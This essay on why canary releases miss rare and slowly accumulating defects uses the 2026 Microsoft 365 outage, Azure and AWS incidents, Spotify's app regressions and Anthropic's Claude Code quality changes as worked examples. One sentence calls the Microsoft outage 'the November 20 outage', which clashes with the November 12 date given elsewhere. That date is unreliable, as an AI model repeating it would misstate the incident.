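The rule of three also requires a run with no failures, which the shop never has because 0.1 percent of its requests normally fail. Among 3 million requests, it expects 3,000 ordinary failures with a standard deviation of about 55, so three extra failures would not be noticeable. An increase of one failure per million requests would reach three standard deviations only after about 9 billion requests, which the shop would take seven and a half years to receive.

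A team can detect rare defects much better by sorting failures by error message and code location. A crash in a function that has never crashed before is worth investigating even if it happens only once. An agent could look for such errors in every canary.

### When more traffic does not help

The formula treats each request as a separate trial. But many rare faults depend on a condition that all requests share, such as a full disk, a leap day or a region that has taken over another's traffic. If the condition occurs on one day in 100, a one-day canary has about a 1 percent chance of running on such a day, however many requests it serves.

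A longer rollout is more likely to encounter the condition, but the chance rises slowly. Amazon's typical rollout of up to five days would encounter it about 5 percent of the time, and a rollout would have to last 298 days to have a 95 percent chance. The rule of three also applies to days instead of requests. After 100 days without trouble, a team can rule out only conditions that occur on more than about 3 days in 100, or roughly once a month.

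Running the change in several regions adds evidence if conditions differ between them. With ten regions whose conditions are independent, the chance that at least one meets the one-in-100 condition on a given day is about 10 percent. But a holiday or a worldwide surge in traffic affects all the regions at once, so in those cases ten regions provide little more evidence than one.

A rare condition can also be several common ones occurring together. Suppose a service is short of servers on one day in 5 and, independently, receives extra traffic from another service on one day in 20. Both happen on one day in 100. During a month-long rollout, the team would probably see about six days with too few servers and one or two with extra traffic. It might reasonably conclude that the new version copes with both, although it probably wouldn't have seen them on the same day.

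All this arithmetic assumes that a fault is as likely to appear when somebody is watching for it as when nobody is.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

A coincidence of this kind kept most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, out of their mailboxes for almost a day. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 the next day, with access partial or intermittent in places. Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and other services that depend on Exchange Online also had problems.

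Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the November 20 outage to a latent Windows defect in the network gateway, the servers that route users' connections to Exchange Online. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used, not standard Windows.

Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in an update meant to fix an earlier problem. According to the company's preliminary report of November 15, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update "went through safe deployment" over several weeks. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with the conditions that trigger the defect occurring on about one day a month.

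The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one process at a time use shared data, while the others wait. If each request needs a lock for one millisecond, the lock can serve at most 1,000 requests a second. In a standard model of queues with random arrivals, a request spends 5 milliseconds on average waiting for and using the lock at 800 requests a second, 20 milliseconds at 950 and 100 milliseconds at 990. At 1,000, the queue grows without limit. A server can therefore respond normally at its usual load and stop responding when the load rises by a quarter.

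This also helps explain why Microsoft's load tests missed the problem. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, the parts of a processor that work in parallel. In the example, a machine with few cores might run out of processing power at 600 requests a second, so the lock would never be more than 60 percent busy. A more powerful machine could accept enough requests to overwhelm the lock, which made the newer servers more vulnerable.

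Three conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateway, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. The preliminary report had put the missing capacity at nearly 14 percent and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before, not planned maintenance.

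There was some warning before the outage. The Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours earlier, and according to the preliminary report, isolated servers in some regions began to fail during that period. Single servers presumably fail often in a large network, so these failures would have stood out only if somebody had noticed that they shared a cause.

### How the failure spread

When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent that server's users to healthy servers, as designed. The extra load made those servers more likely to fail too. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

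Three conditions that are harmless on their own can do this together. In a simplified example, a gateway has 100 servers, and the defect freezes any server with a load above 80 units. Peak traffic is 6,500 units, and Teams adds another 500.

| Situation | Total load | Servers available | Load on each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic, 14 servers missing | 6,500 | 86 | 76 |
| Peak traffic plus Teams | 7,000 | 100 | 70 |
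| Peak traffic plus Teams, 14 servers missing | 7,000 | 86 | 81 |

Only the last case crosses the limit. After one server freezes, the other 85 carry 82 units each, and after 20 freeze, the remaining 66 carry 106 each. If healthy software could handle 100 units per server, no one would have noticed the same peak.

A small canary can't reproduce such a cascade even if all three conditions occur while it is running. If 5 of the 100 servers have the defect and freeze, the other 95 still run the old version and can take over their traffic. Five frozen servers should be enough to stop the rollout, but the team might badly underestimate the danger, since a full release would do far more than 20 times as much harm.

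Microsoft had also divided its gateway into separate "capacity units" in different regions. According to Information Age, these divisions failed to contain the cascade because of "a separate issue", which the preliminary report did not explain. The outage became global only because this safeguard failed as well as the servers.

### Why recovery took a day

Microsoft's engineers received a high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC. Three hours later they determined that the high load came from missing servers, not from a rise in traffic. They restarted servers, tried to bypass components and moved traffic, but the restarted servers stopped responding again once users reconnected.

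In the example, restarting the servers would not be enough at peak hours. Even if all 86 came back together, they could carry only 6,880 of the 7,000 units before freezing. If only ten restarted while the rest stayed frozen, each would face 700 units. Engineers would have to hold back most of the traffic, wait for a quieter hour or remove the defect.

Constantin quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, who wrote that the company's usual rollback, staged release and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. This fix forward restored old logic instead of adding new logic, which probably made it less risky.

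Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says the engineers began installing the repair update at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage began. They brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Webmail had recovered worldwide by 14:17, and the remaining disruption ended about two hours later, almost nine hours after installation began.

Some effects outlasted the repair. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), which quotes the news site Neowin on the final report, says all queued business email eventually arrived. But some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received failure notices. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery, because the feature lacked current threat information.

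Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, and it plans to improve its automatic notices by the end of 2026. Other repairs run into 2027, and according to 365Fanatic some have no date yet. Restoring the old code removed this defect, but it did not repair the divisions between regions or prepare automated recovery for a failure this broad, and both weaknesses would also matter if another dormant defect appeared.

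Microsoft said on November 13 that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026). The same statement blamed a network capacity upgrade, but Microsoft later attributed the outage to the July update instead. By Microsoft's account, the outage is evidence about the limits of staged rollout, not about the quality of AI-written code.

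### Azure Front Door, October 2025

A year earlier, a different dormant defect had disrupted Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' sites and many of Microsoft's own products. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a notice to Microsoft 365 customers, dates the disruption from 15:45 UTC on October 29 to 00:05 the next day, or 8 hours and 20 minutes.

Early notices blamed a faulty configuration change. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), for example, repeated Microsoft's description of the trigger as an "inadvertent configuration change". But according to paddo, Microsoft later said the customer settings involved were valid. Two versions of the system that processes such settings had handled them, and the result triggered a dormant bug. Azure had staged rollout and a saved configuration known to work, but no test covered the two versions together.

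A stricter check on customers' settings would not have helped, because the settings were valid. Testing each version of the control system separately would not have helped either. Amazon's tests, which run half the servers on each version, are designed to catch faults between versions, but such a test would also have needed settings like the ones that triggered this fault.

Azure's recovery was deliberately slow, like the one in November 2026. Engineers reloaded configurations and gradually spread traffic across many machines to avoid overloading services as they came back.

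### More changes, more dormant defects

Dormant defects accumulate. In a steady state,

number of dormant defects = new ones per day × average days each stays dormant.

Suppose a team merges 192 changes a day, 1 in 1,000 of them introduces a dormant defect, and each defect stays dormant for a year on average. At any time the service contains about 70 dormant defects. If agents triple the merges to 576 a day and the quality of each change stays the same, the number eventually rises to about 210.

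The increase takes time to appear. If every dormant defect has the same chance of surfacing on any given day, the service has about 101 dormant defects three months after the tripling and 158 after a year. Since each defect surfaces after a year on average, the annual rate of these incidents rises from 70 to about 101 in the first three months, which is less than a quarter of the eventual increase. A company that judged coding agents by its incident count in the first quarter of using them would be far too optimistic.

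Studies of changes after merge have the same problem. Kraishan followed pull requests for 90 days when comparing revert rates. If defects stay dormant for a year on average, only about 22 percent of them would surface in that time. Similar revert rates for agents and people therefore don't establish that both leave the same number of dormant defects, since a difference would barely show within 90 days.

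Tripling the number of dormant defects can more than triple the number of severe outages, because some outages happen only when two defects combine. In November 2026, one fault froze Microsoft's servers and another stopped the regional divisions from containing the failure. A company with three times as many dormant defects in both its services and its safeguards has nine times as many pairs that could combine this way. Most pairs are unrelated, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to change safeguards less often than ordinary features and to review changes to them more carefully.

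A company can also keep the number of dormant defects down by finding them or deleting their code before the conditions that trigger them occur. Knight Capital's Power Peg function remained dangerous for seven years because nobody did either. If agents introduce defects three times as fast but also find or remove them three times as fast, the number of dormant ones stays the same.

### Creating the rare condition on purpose

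A team that knows which rare condition matters can often create it in an afternoon with load tests, fault injection or failover drills, instead of waiting for something that happens one day in 100.

A load test sends a service more traffic than it normally receives. Microsoft's experience shows that passing one is weak evidence that a service will hold up if the test machines differ from those in production. The test needs both the newest and the oldest hardware, a realistic mix of traffic, and enough load to find the point where the service fails. In the lock example, a test at the usual 800 requests a second would show a small delay, but steadily increasing the load to 1,000 would reveal the fault.

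If a full copy of production is too expensive, a team can use a canary machine instead. The load balancer sends that machine a growing share of real traffic, perhaps up to 150 percent of the machine's normal peak, and takes the traffic away as soon as responses slow down. Only users on that machine risk delays. The test also shows how the new version behaves under unusually heavy load, which an ordinary canary normally does not.

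Such a test would have had a good chance of revealing the July defect if the machine had enough cores and the traffic included something like the Teams load. It would not have shown how the rest of the network reacts when servers freeze.

Fault injection deliberately causes a failure, for example by switching off a machine, delaying a database's responses or giving a program a damaged file. It can test combinations of conditions, but their number grows quickly. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. At an hour each, the sets of three would take more than 47 days in one test environment, or about five days in ten environments running in parallel.

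No team could do that for each of 576 daily merges. A team could instead run the whole set once a week on the latest version, using agents to set up the tests and investigate failures. Defects that the tests can trigger would then stay dormant for days instead of a year. In the earlier example, the tests would need to catch about two-thirds of new dormant defects to bring the total back from 210 to about 70. That is hard because the tests cover only conditions that a person or agent thought to list.

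A failover drill moves traffic from one system to another to check that the second can take over. Office Watch reports that Microsoft Teams could move between two gateways, but Exchange Online could not switch away from its gateway "for scale reasons". Teams' failover worked, but it added load to the only gateway that Exchange Online could use. Engineers running a drill therefore have to monitor the services already on the receiving system as well as the one that moves.

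Drills are difficult to time because operators prefer quiet hours, when a mistake affects fewer people, but the November defect appeared only at peak traffic. A drill at three in the morning would probably have missed it. One compromise is to drill at the local peak in a single small region, with some servers deliberately taken offline. Such a drill is only as safe as the barriers between regions, so the operator should test those first with artificial traffic.

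Teams also need to practice recovery, because few canaries would reveal that a service can't restart while its users are waiting. Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. A team can practice in a test environment by freezing most of the servers, letting a large queue of requests build up and then trying to restart.

### Checking every possible order of events

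Some rare conditions are too brief or too numerous to create one by one. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a race between two copies of a program that managed records in the internet's address system. paddo describes how one copy stalled, resumed and applied an outdated plan just after the other had applied a newer one. While cleaning up old plans, the other copy then deleted the record that had just gone live. AWS's database service DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours, and other services were affected for about fourteen.

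If two programs each take ten steps, the steps can happen in 184,756 orders. A canary release tests only the orders that happen to occur, and the dangerous one might require a delay of a specific length. Formal verification uses a computer to check every order in a precise model of the system, or to prove that none leads to a forbidden state. For race conditions, this can be far more thorough than testing.

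A formal check covers only what the model includes. A model of Microsoft's gateway might have shown correctly that every request eventually gets the lock, but not that the wait becomes too long under load. A model of Azure Front Door would have had to include both versions of the control system. Agents could make such models easier to write, though preferably a different agent would write the model than wrote the code. Formal checks are probably most worthwhile for small programs that many others depend on, such as those that manage locks, permissions or addresses.

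### Limiting the damage from unknown defects

Unlike these methods, limiting how far a failure can spread doesn't require anyone to anticipate a condition or a forbidden state. An operator can divide a service into separate cells, each with its own servers and users, and prevent one cell's traffic from overloading another. If one of ten equal cells fails, 90 percent of users are unaffected.

If users stay assigned to a failed cell, they have to wait even when other cells have room. Moving them to other cells is the right response to a broken cable, but not to a fault triggered by load. A compromise is to cap the extra traffic each cell accepts. With a cap of 5 percent, for example, nine healthy cells could take over almost half of a failed cell's traffic and refuse the rest.

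Refusing some requests can also stop a cascade within a cell. In the gateway example, 86 servers could carry 6,880 units without freezing, and the load was 7,000. Turning away less than 2 percent of the traffic would have kept every server running. The operator would not have needed to know about the lock, only to set the limit below the load at which servers fail. Finding that load requires tests on realistic hardware. Tests on machines without the problem would have led to a limit of 90 units per server, and the servers would have frozen before reaching it.

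paddo points out that such controls work whether or not anyone has just released a change. They are therefore better suited than rollback to a defect that surfaces months after its release. But they are software too and can contain dormant defects of their own, as Microsoft's regional barriers apparently did. An operator can find out only by making a cell fail on purpose and checking that its neighbours keep working.

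## Harm that builds up too slowly for a canary to see

Unlike dormant defects, some faults do harm from the first request, but too little for a canary to detect. One fault's effect may grow over days or weeks, or many small regressions may pass their checks individually but add up. Some harm, such as a security hole or worse answers from an AI product, never appears in operational measurements.

### Leaks and damaged data

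A memory leak is a fault that makes a program keep memory it no longer needs. Suppose each of the online shop's servers has 12 gigabytes of spare memory, and a new version leaks 100 megabytes an hour. During an hour-long canary, the leak uses less than 1 percent of the spare memory, and the servers handle requests as fast as before. After five days, the servers run out of memory. If the shop updated them all on the same afternoon, they will fail at about the same time.

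Frequent releases can hide a memory leak, because each deployment restarts the program and frees the memory. A team that deploys every day might not notice the leak until a holiday, when nobody releases anything for a week.

The team can catch the leak earlier by measuring how fast memory use grows instead of how high it is. Memory use also grows as caches fill, so the control again has to be a freshly started copy of the old version. Leaks are harder to find on phones. Maestro, which sells tools for testing mobile apps, reports that teams often detect memory leaks and battery drain only months after a staged rollout, if at all.

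Silent data corruption also grows with time. Suppose the shop's new address code drops the flat number from 1 in 1,000 of the addresses it saves. Every save succeeds, so the error rate stays normal. If customers save 20,000 addresses a day, a 5 percent canary damages about one a day, and the full release damages about 20. The shop may find out only when parcels don't arrive. By then it could have hundreds of bad addresses, which a rollback would not repair.

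A data audit, in which a program regularly checks stored records, can find such damage, but it needs an independent copy of what the customer typed. Checking that every address has a postcode would miss the damage, and requiring a flat number would flag valid addresses that don't have one. The shop could keep the original entries for 30 days, though it would then need more storage and have more personal data to protect. If people have to check the records by hand, they would need to sample about 3,000 recent addresses, by the rule of three, for a 95 percent chance of including a damaged one.

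Spotify had a related problem with media files. Singer reports that when the company couldn't process some files, no alert went out, so the effect on publishing could go unnoticed for hours. Spotify now monitors the process from end to end.

### Forty releases that each pass

Suppose the shop's pages take 500 milliseconds on average, and the pipeline stops any release that is more than 1 percent slower than the version before it. Each of the next 40 releases adds 0.2 percent. The total slowdown is

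1.002⁴⁰ − 1 = 8.3 percent.

| Release | Average response time | Slower than the previous release | Slower than the starting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 ms | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 505 ms | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 520 ms | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 542 ms | 0.2% | 8.3% |

Every release passes because it is compared with the previous version, which already contains all the earlier slowdowns. A check against the starting version would stop the fifth release. The full slowdown takes about nine months with weekly releases, but only two and a half days at 16 deployments a day, the pace Stripe reported in 2023.

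The example assumes that every release makes the pages slower. If gains and losses of 0.2 percent were equally likely, they would mostly cancel out, and after 40 releases the pages would typically be about 1.3 percent faster or slower. But new features tend to add work, and few engineers look for savings of 0.2 percent.

Lowering the alarm limit is of limited help, because small differences take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of response times equals their average. The shop's 5 percent canary then needs about 14 hours before a 1 percent slowdown is three standard errors from zero, far enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 0.2 percent slowdown takes 25 times as many requests, or about two weeks.

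Companies that sell release tools disagree about how large a regression should fail a rollout. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, recommends setting the limit at the smallest regression that matters to users. This deliberately lets smaller ones through, although Rydberg also warns that unnoticed losses of 0.2 percent compound. GrowthBook's *Canary releases for AI models* recommends failing a rollout as soon as any harm, however slight, is statistically certain. This rule is stricter, but a 0.2 percent slowdown still passes if the canary ends before the two weeks are up.

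Spotify requires teams to monitor guardrail metrics in every experiment. These are measurements that must not get worse while a team tries to improve something else. Rydberg attributes the rollback of 42 percent of experiments to these checks, but the figure also includes changes that merely failed to improve their target, so it can't be used to estimate how many changes do harm.

### Spotify's mobile app

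Spotify found that small changes were adding up to make its app larger. *The What, Why, and How of Mastering App Size* (2023) describes an automatic check that blocks any pull request adding more than 50 kilobytes until a dedicated team approves it. Most pull requests add less, so the app kept growing without setting off the check. The article cites a Google experiment in which each extra 6 megabytes reduced the share of people who installed an app by 1 percent. About 120 pull requests of just under 50 kilobytes would add that much.

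Spotify responded by measuring the whole app as well as each change. It calculates how much every part of the latest version contributes to its size, assigns each part to the team that owns it, and shows the teams how they compare. A team that needs to add a lot usually has to prove that the change will benefit the business. Shrinking the app has drawbacks too, because smaller code is often slower or harder to read.

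Size is easy to track because a computer can measure it exactly, but speed and stability vary with the phone, the network and the user. Each weekly release of the app contains hundreds of changes, according to Spotify. Singer wrote in September 2026 that individual releases can look healthy while smaller regressions accumulate or affect particular phones. An average can hide a problem on one kind of phone. If the app becomes 20 percent slower on a phone that 0.5 percent of users own, the average slowdown across all users is only 0.1 percent.

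Singer describes a cycle that has repeated at Spotify for more than a decade. The company concentrates on new features, signs of poor quality build up, and it moves people to quality work and broadens its guardrail metrics. Later, problems appear that the new metrics don't cover. AI has sped up the cycle because the app changes faster. InfoQ lists testing and observability (the ability to tell from measurements what a system is doing) among the areas Spotify has adapted in response to its higher volume of changes.

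Broader metrics should catch more regressions, but Singer acknowledges that they have never ended the cycle. The Pragmatic Engineer, an outside critic, puts more of the blame on Spotify's priorities. It stopped publishing video podcasts there in 2026 after concluding that reliability "takes a back seat" across much of the company.

### Security holes

Waiting longer does not help if no measurement records the harm. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's address page and drops the check that customers can open only their own addresses. Ordinary customers notice nothing. Requests that the server should refuse now succeed, so the error rate may fall. A month-long canary would look as healthy as an hour-long one unless somebody found the flaw and the team noticed.

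The team can instead test the canary with requests it should refuse, such as one customer's request for another's address, and stop the release if any succeed. This takes little time or effort, but it covers only the forbidden actions that somebody thought to try.

### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

AI products can fail in a similar way. As GrowthBook points out, a language model that invents facts returns the same success code as one that answers correctly. This kind of failure affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the agent's quality to three changes.

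On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high, the model sometimes thought so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 Anthropic changed it back to high.

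On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude remembered less and less of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

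On April 16, Anthropic released an instruction telling the model to keep its text short, including a limit of 25 words between actions. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the instructions one at a time to see what each did. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

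Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

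Internal checks failed for a different reason each time. Tests did detect the loss from lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The memory bug got past human and AI reviewers, automated tests and internal use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The tests that cleared the short-answer instruction were too narrow.

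By deleting the reasoning, the memory bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Comparing usage per session, an ordinary measurement, might have revealed the bug, especially if sessions that had been idle were compared separately.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, and to run every change to the model's standing instructions through a broad set of tests for each model. It also promised a soak period (another name for bake time) and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

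The episode shows how a company can release product changes without noticing their harm. It is not evidence that AI-written code is worse, because Anthropic does not say whether an agent wrote any of the three changes, and only one involved a coding error. The others were a new default and a new instruction, both of which worked as written.

### Measuring worse answers

paddo doubts that gradual rollout can catch such problems, because showing a change to 5 percent of users for six hours reveals nothing if the complaints arrive three weeks later. That is a good argument against a six-hour stage, but a longer comparison can use the complaints themselves. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 normally complains each week, and a worse version doubles the rate. With 100,000 users on each version, the team would expect about 100 complaints from one group and 200 from the other, a difference far too large for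 chance. The old version has to stay in use until the complaints arrive, and the team has to record which version each person was using.

Grading the answers can be faster. If the old version completes 70 percent of tasks and the new one 67 percent, a team needs about 4,300 graded tasks from each before the difference reaches three standard errors. GrowthBook notes that a 1 percent canary on a small product might collect only 200 interactions in 48 hours. For a busy product, finding a grader that agrees with the users is harder than collecting enough tasks.

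Testing a change on a fixed set of sample tasks exposes no users to it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, argues that such tests can replace live experiments only under strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and may stop holding over time. Noise also makes it hard to judge how useful a test is. In Schultzberg's example, the test explains 60 percent of the variation in results with real users, but a simple estimate gives 24 percent.

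### Keeping some users on an old version

The most direct way to measure accumulated harm is a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on an old version while everyone else gets updates. Suppose the shop in the earlier example keeps 1 percent of its customers on the starting version. By release 40, the two groups' response times differ by 8.3 percent. With the same variation in response times as before, the team needs only about an hour of the holdout's traffic to be sure of that difference, whereas a canary would have needed two weeks to detect each 0.2 percent step.

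A holdout is a better fixed baseline than last year's measurements because it runs alongside the new version. But the customers in it wait months for improvements, the team has to add security fixes to the old version separately, and the old version must be able to read data written by 40 later versions.

A team can avoid most of these drawbacks by updating the program for everyone and using flags to keep only the new features off for the holdout. The comparison then won't show any slowdown in code that both groups run.

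Mobile apps have something like a natural holdout, because many people update late. These people may differ from those who update at once, perhaps because they own older phones. Nextdoor's *Catching Anomalies Early in Mobile App Releases* accounts for this by comparing how much each group changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If people who updated go from 10 sessions a week to 9.7, while those who didn't go from 8 to 8.1, the estimated effect of the update is a loss of 0.4 sessions a week. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update.

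Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, used this method to detect a fall in app sessions ten days before it would have shown up in the company's week-by-week figures. The faulty version had then reached less than 1 percent of its iPhone users. A single bad release caused that fall, but to find many small regressions, the company would have to compare versions many releases apart.

A holdout also doesn't identify which releases caused the slowdown. Repeatedly halving the list of releases works when only one is responsible, but here the first 20 and the last 20 would each slow things down by about 4 percent. Useful features may justify part of the slowdown, so the team also needs to measure what customers gained.

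### Adding up the small losses

The team can also add up the canary results it already has. In the 14-hour canary described earlier, chance typically moves the measured difference by about a third of a percentage point, enough to hide a slowdown of 0.2 points. Over 40 releases, slowdowns of that size add up to about 8 points. The chance errors partly cancel, so the error in the total is only about 2 points (0.33 × √40), small enough for the slowdown to be visible.

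This takes almost no extra work, but it also adds up any consistent error in the comparison. If cold caches make every new version look 0.1 percent slower than it is, the total after 40 releases will include a false slowdown of 4 percent.

A team that keeps a running total can set a cumulative budget, similar to an error budget. The shop might allow its pages to slow by 2 percent, or 10 milliseconds, in a quarter. The tenth release in the example uses up that budget. The running total is still uncertain then, but a 1 percent holdout could confirm the slowdown in about 16 hours. The shop would then have to make something faster before releasing another feature that slows its pages.

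Such a budget delays features and leads to arguments about which team's budget a slower shared library should count against. It also fails if the team resets the baseline too easily. If each quarter has 40 such releases and takes the speed at the end of the previous quarter as its baseline, pages will be 38 percent slower after a year. As with other stopping rules, a person should have to approve each reset.

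### Longer observation or faster release

Every remedy that depends on waiting conflicts with the pace of agents' work. In a steady state,

changes under observation = new changes per week × weeks each one stays under observation.

Rydberg, in *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?*, reports that 58 teams at Spotify ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in one year, or ten new ones a week. At that rate, 20 would be running at any time if each lasted two weeks, and 130 if each lasted three months. 130 experiments can't each have a separate 1 percent of users, so they would have to share users and might affect each other's results. If agents tripled the number of three-month experiments, nearly 400 would be running at once.

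A longer bake time for the whole release also delays security patches and forces more changes into each batch. It helps with the five-day memory leak but not with harm that takes months to appear.

Technology companies rarely wait long enough to see long-term effects directly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects experience from online platforms, found at least seven that run some single-feature experiments for three months or more. Airbnb's pricing experiments typically last four months. But its participants agreed that they couldn't feasibly run experiments long enough to observe the outcomes they care about most, so platforms usually run short experiments and extrapolate.

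Extrapolation is necessary because early results can overstate or understate a lasting effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment in which about 300,000 users saw a special page after an app update and a similar number saw the usual one. The measured effect shrank quickly and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the third week. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) presents a method that predicts lasting effects from short experiments. In two experiments, it reduced systematic error by an average of 59.8 percent compared with simpler methods. Such methods work when the early data contain some sign of the later effect, so they can't predict the harm from a security hole that nobody has exploited yet.

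A team can avoid some of the conflict by releasing after a short canary and continuing to measure in one holdout that covers all changes together. This keeps releases fast, but the team learns of slow harm late, when thousands of later merges may depend on the changes that caused it. *SQR* (2018), which predates coding agents, reports that companies often left long-term holdouts running and eventually ended them without learning anything. It recommends them only where the team has a clear question to answer.

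Long observation is therefore most worthwhile for changes whose harm is likely to build up slowly or be hard to repair. At the shop, these might include new code that writes customer data, or a new model that answers customers' questions. A change to a button's colour could go out after an hour, with the quarterly holdout as its only later check.
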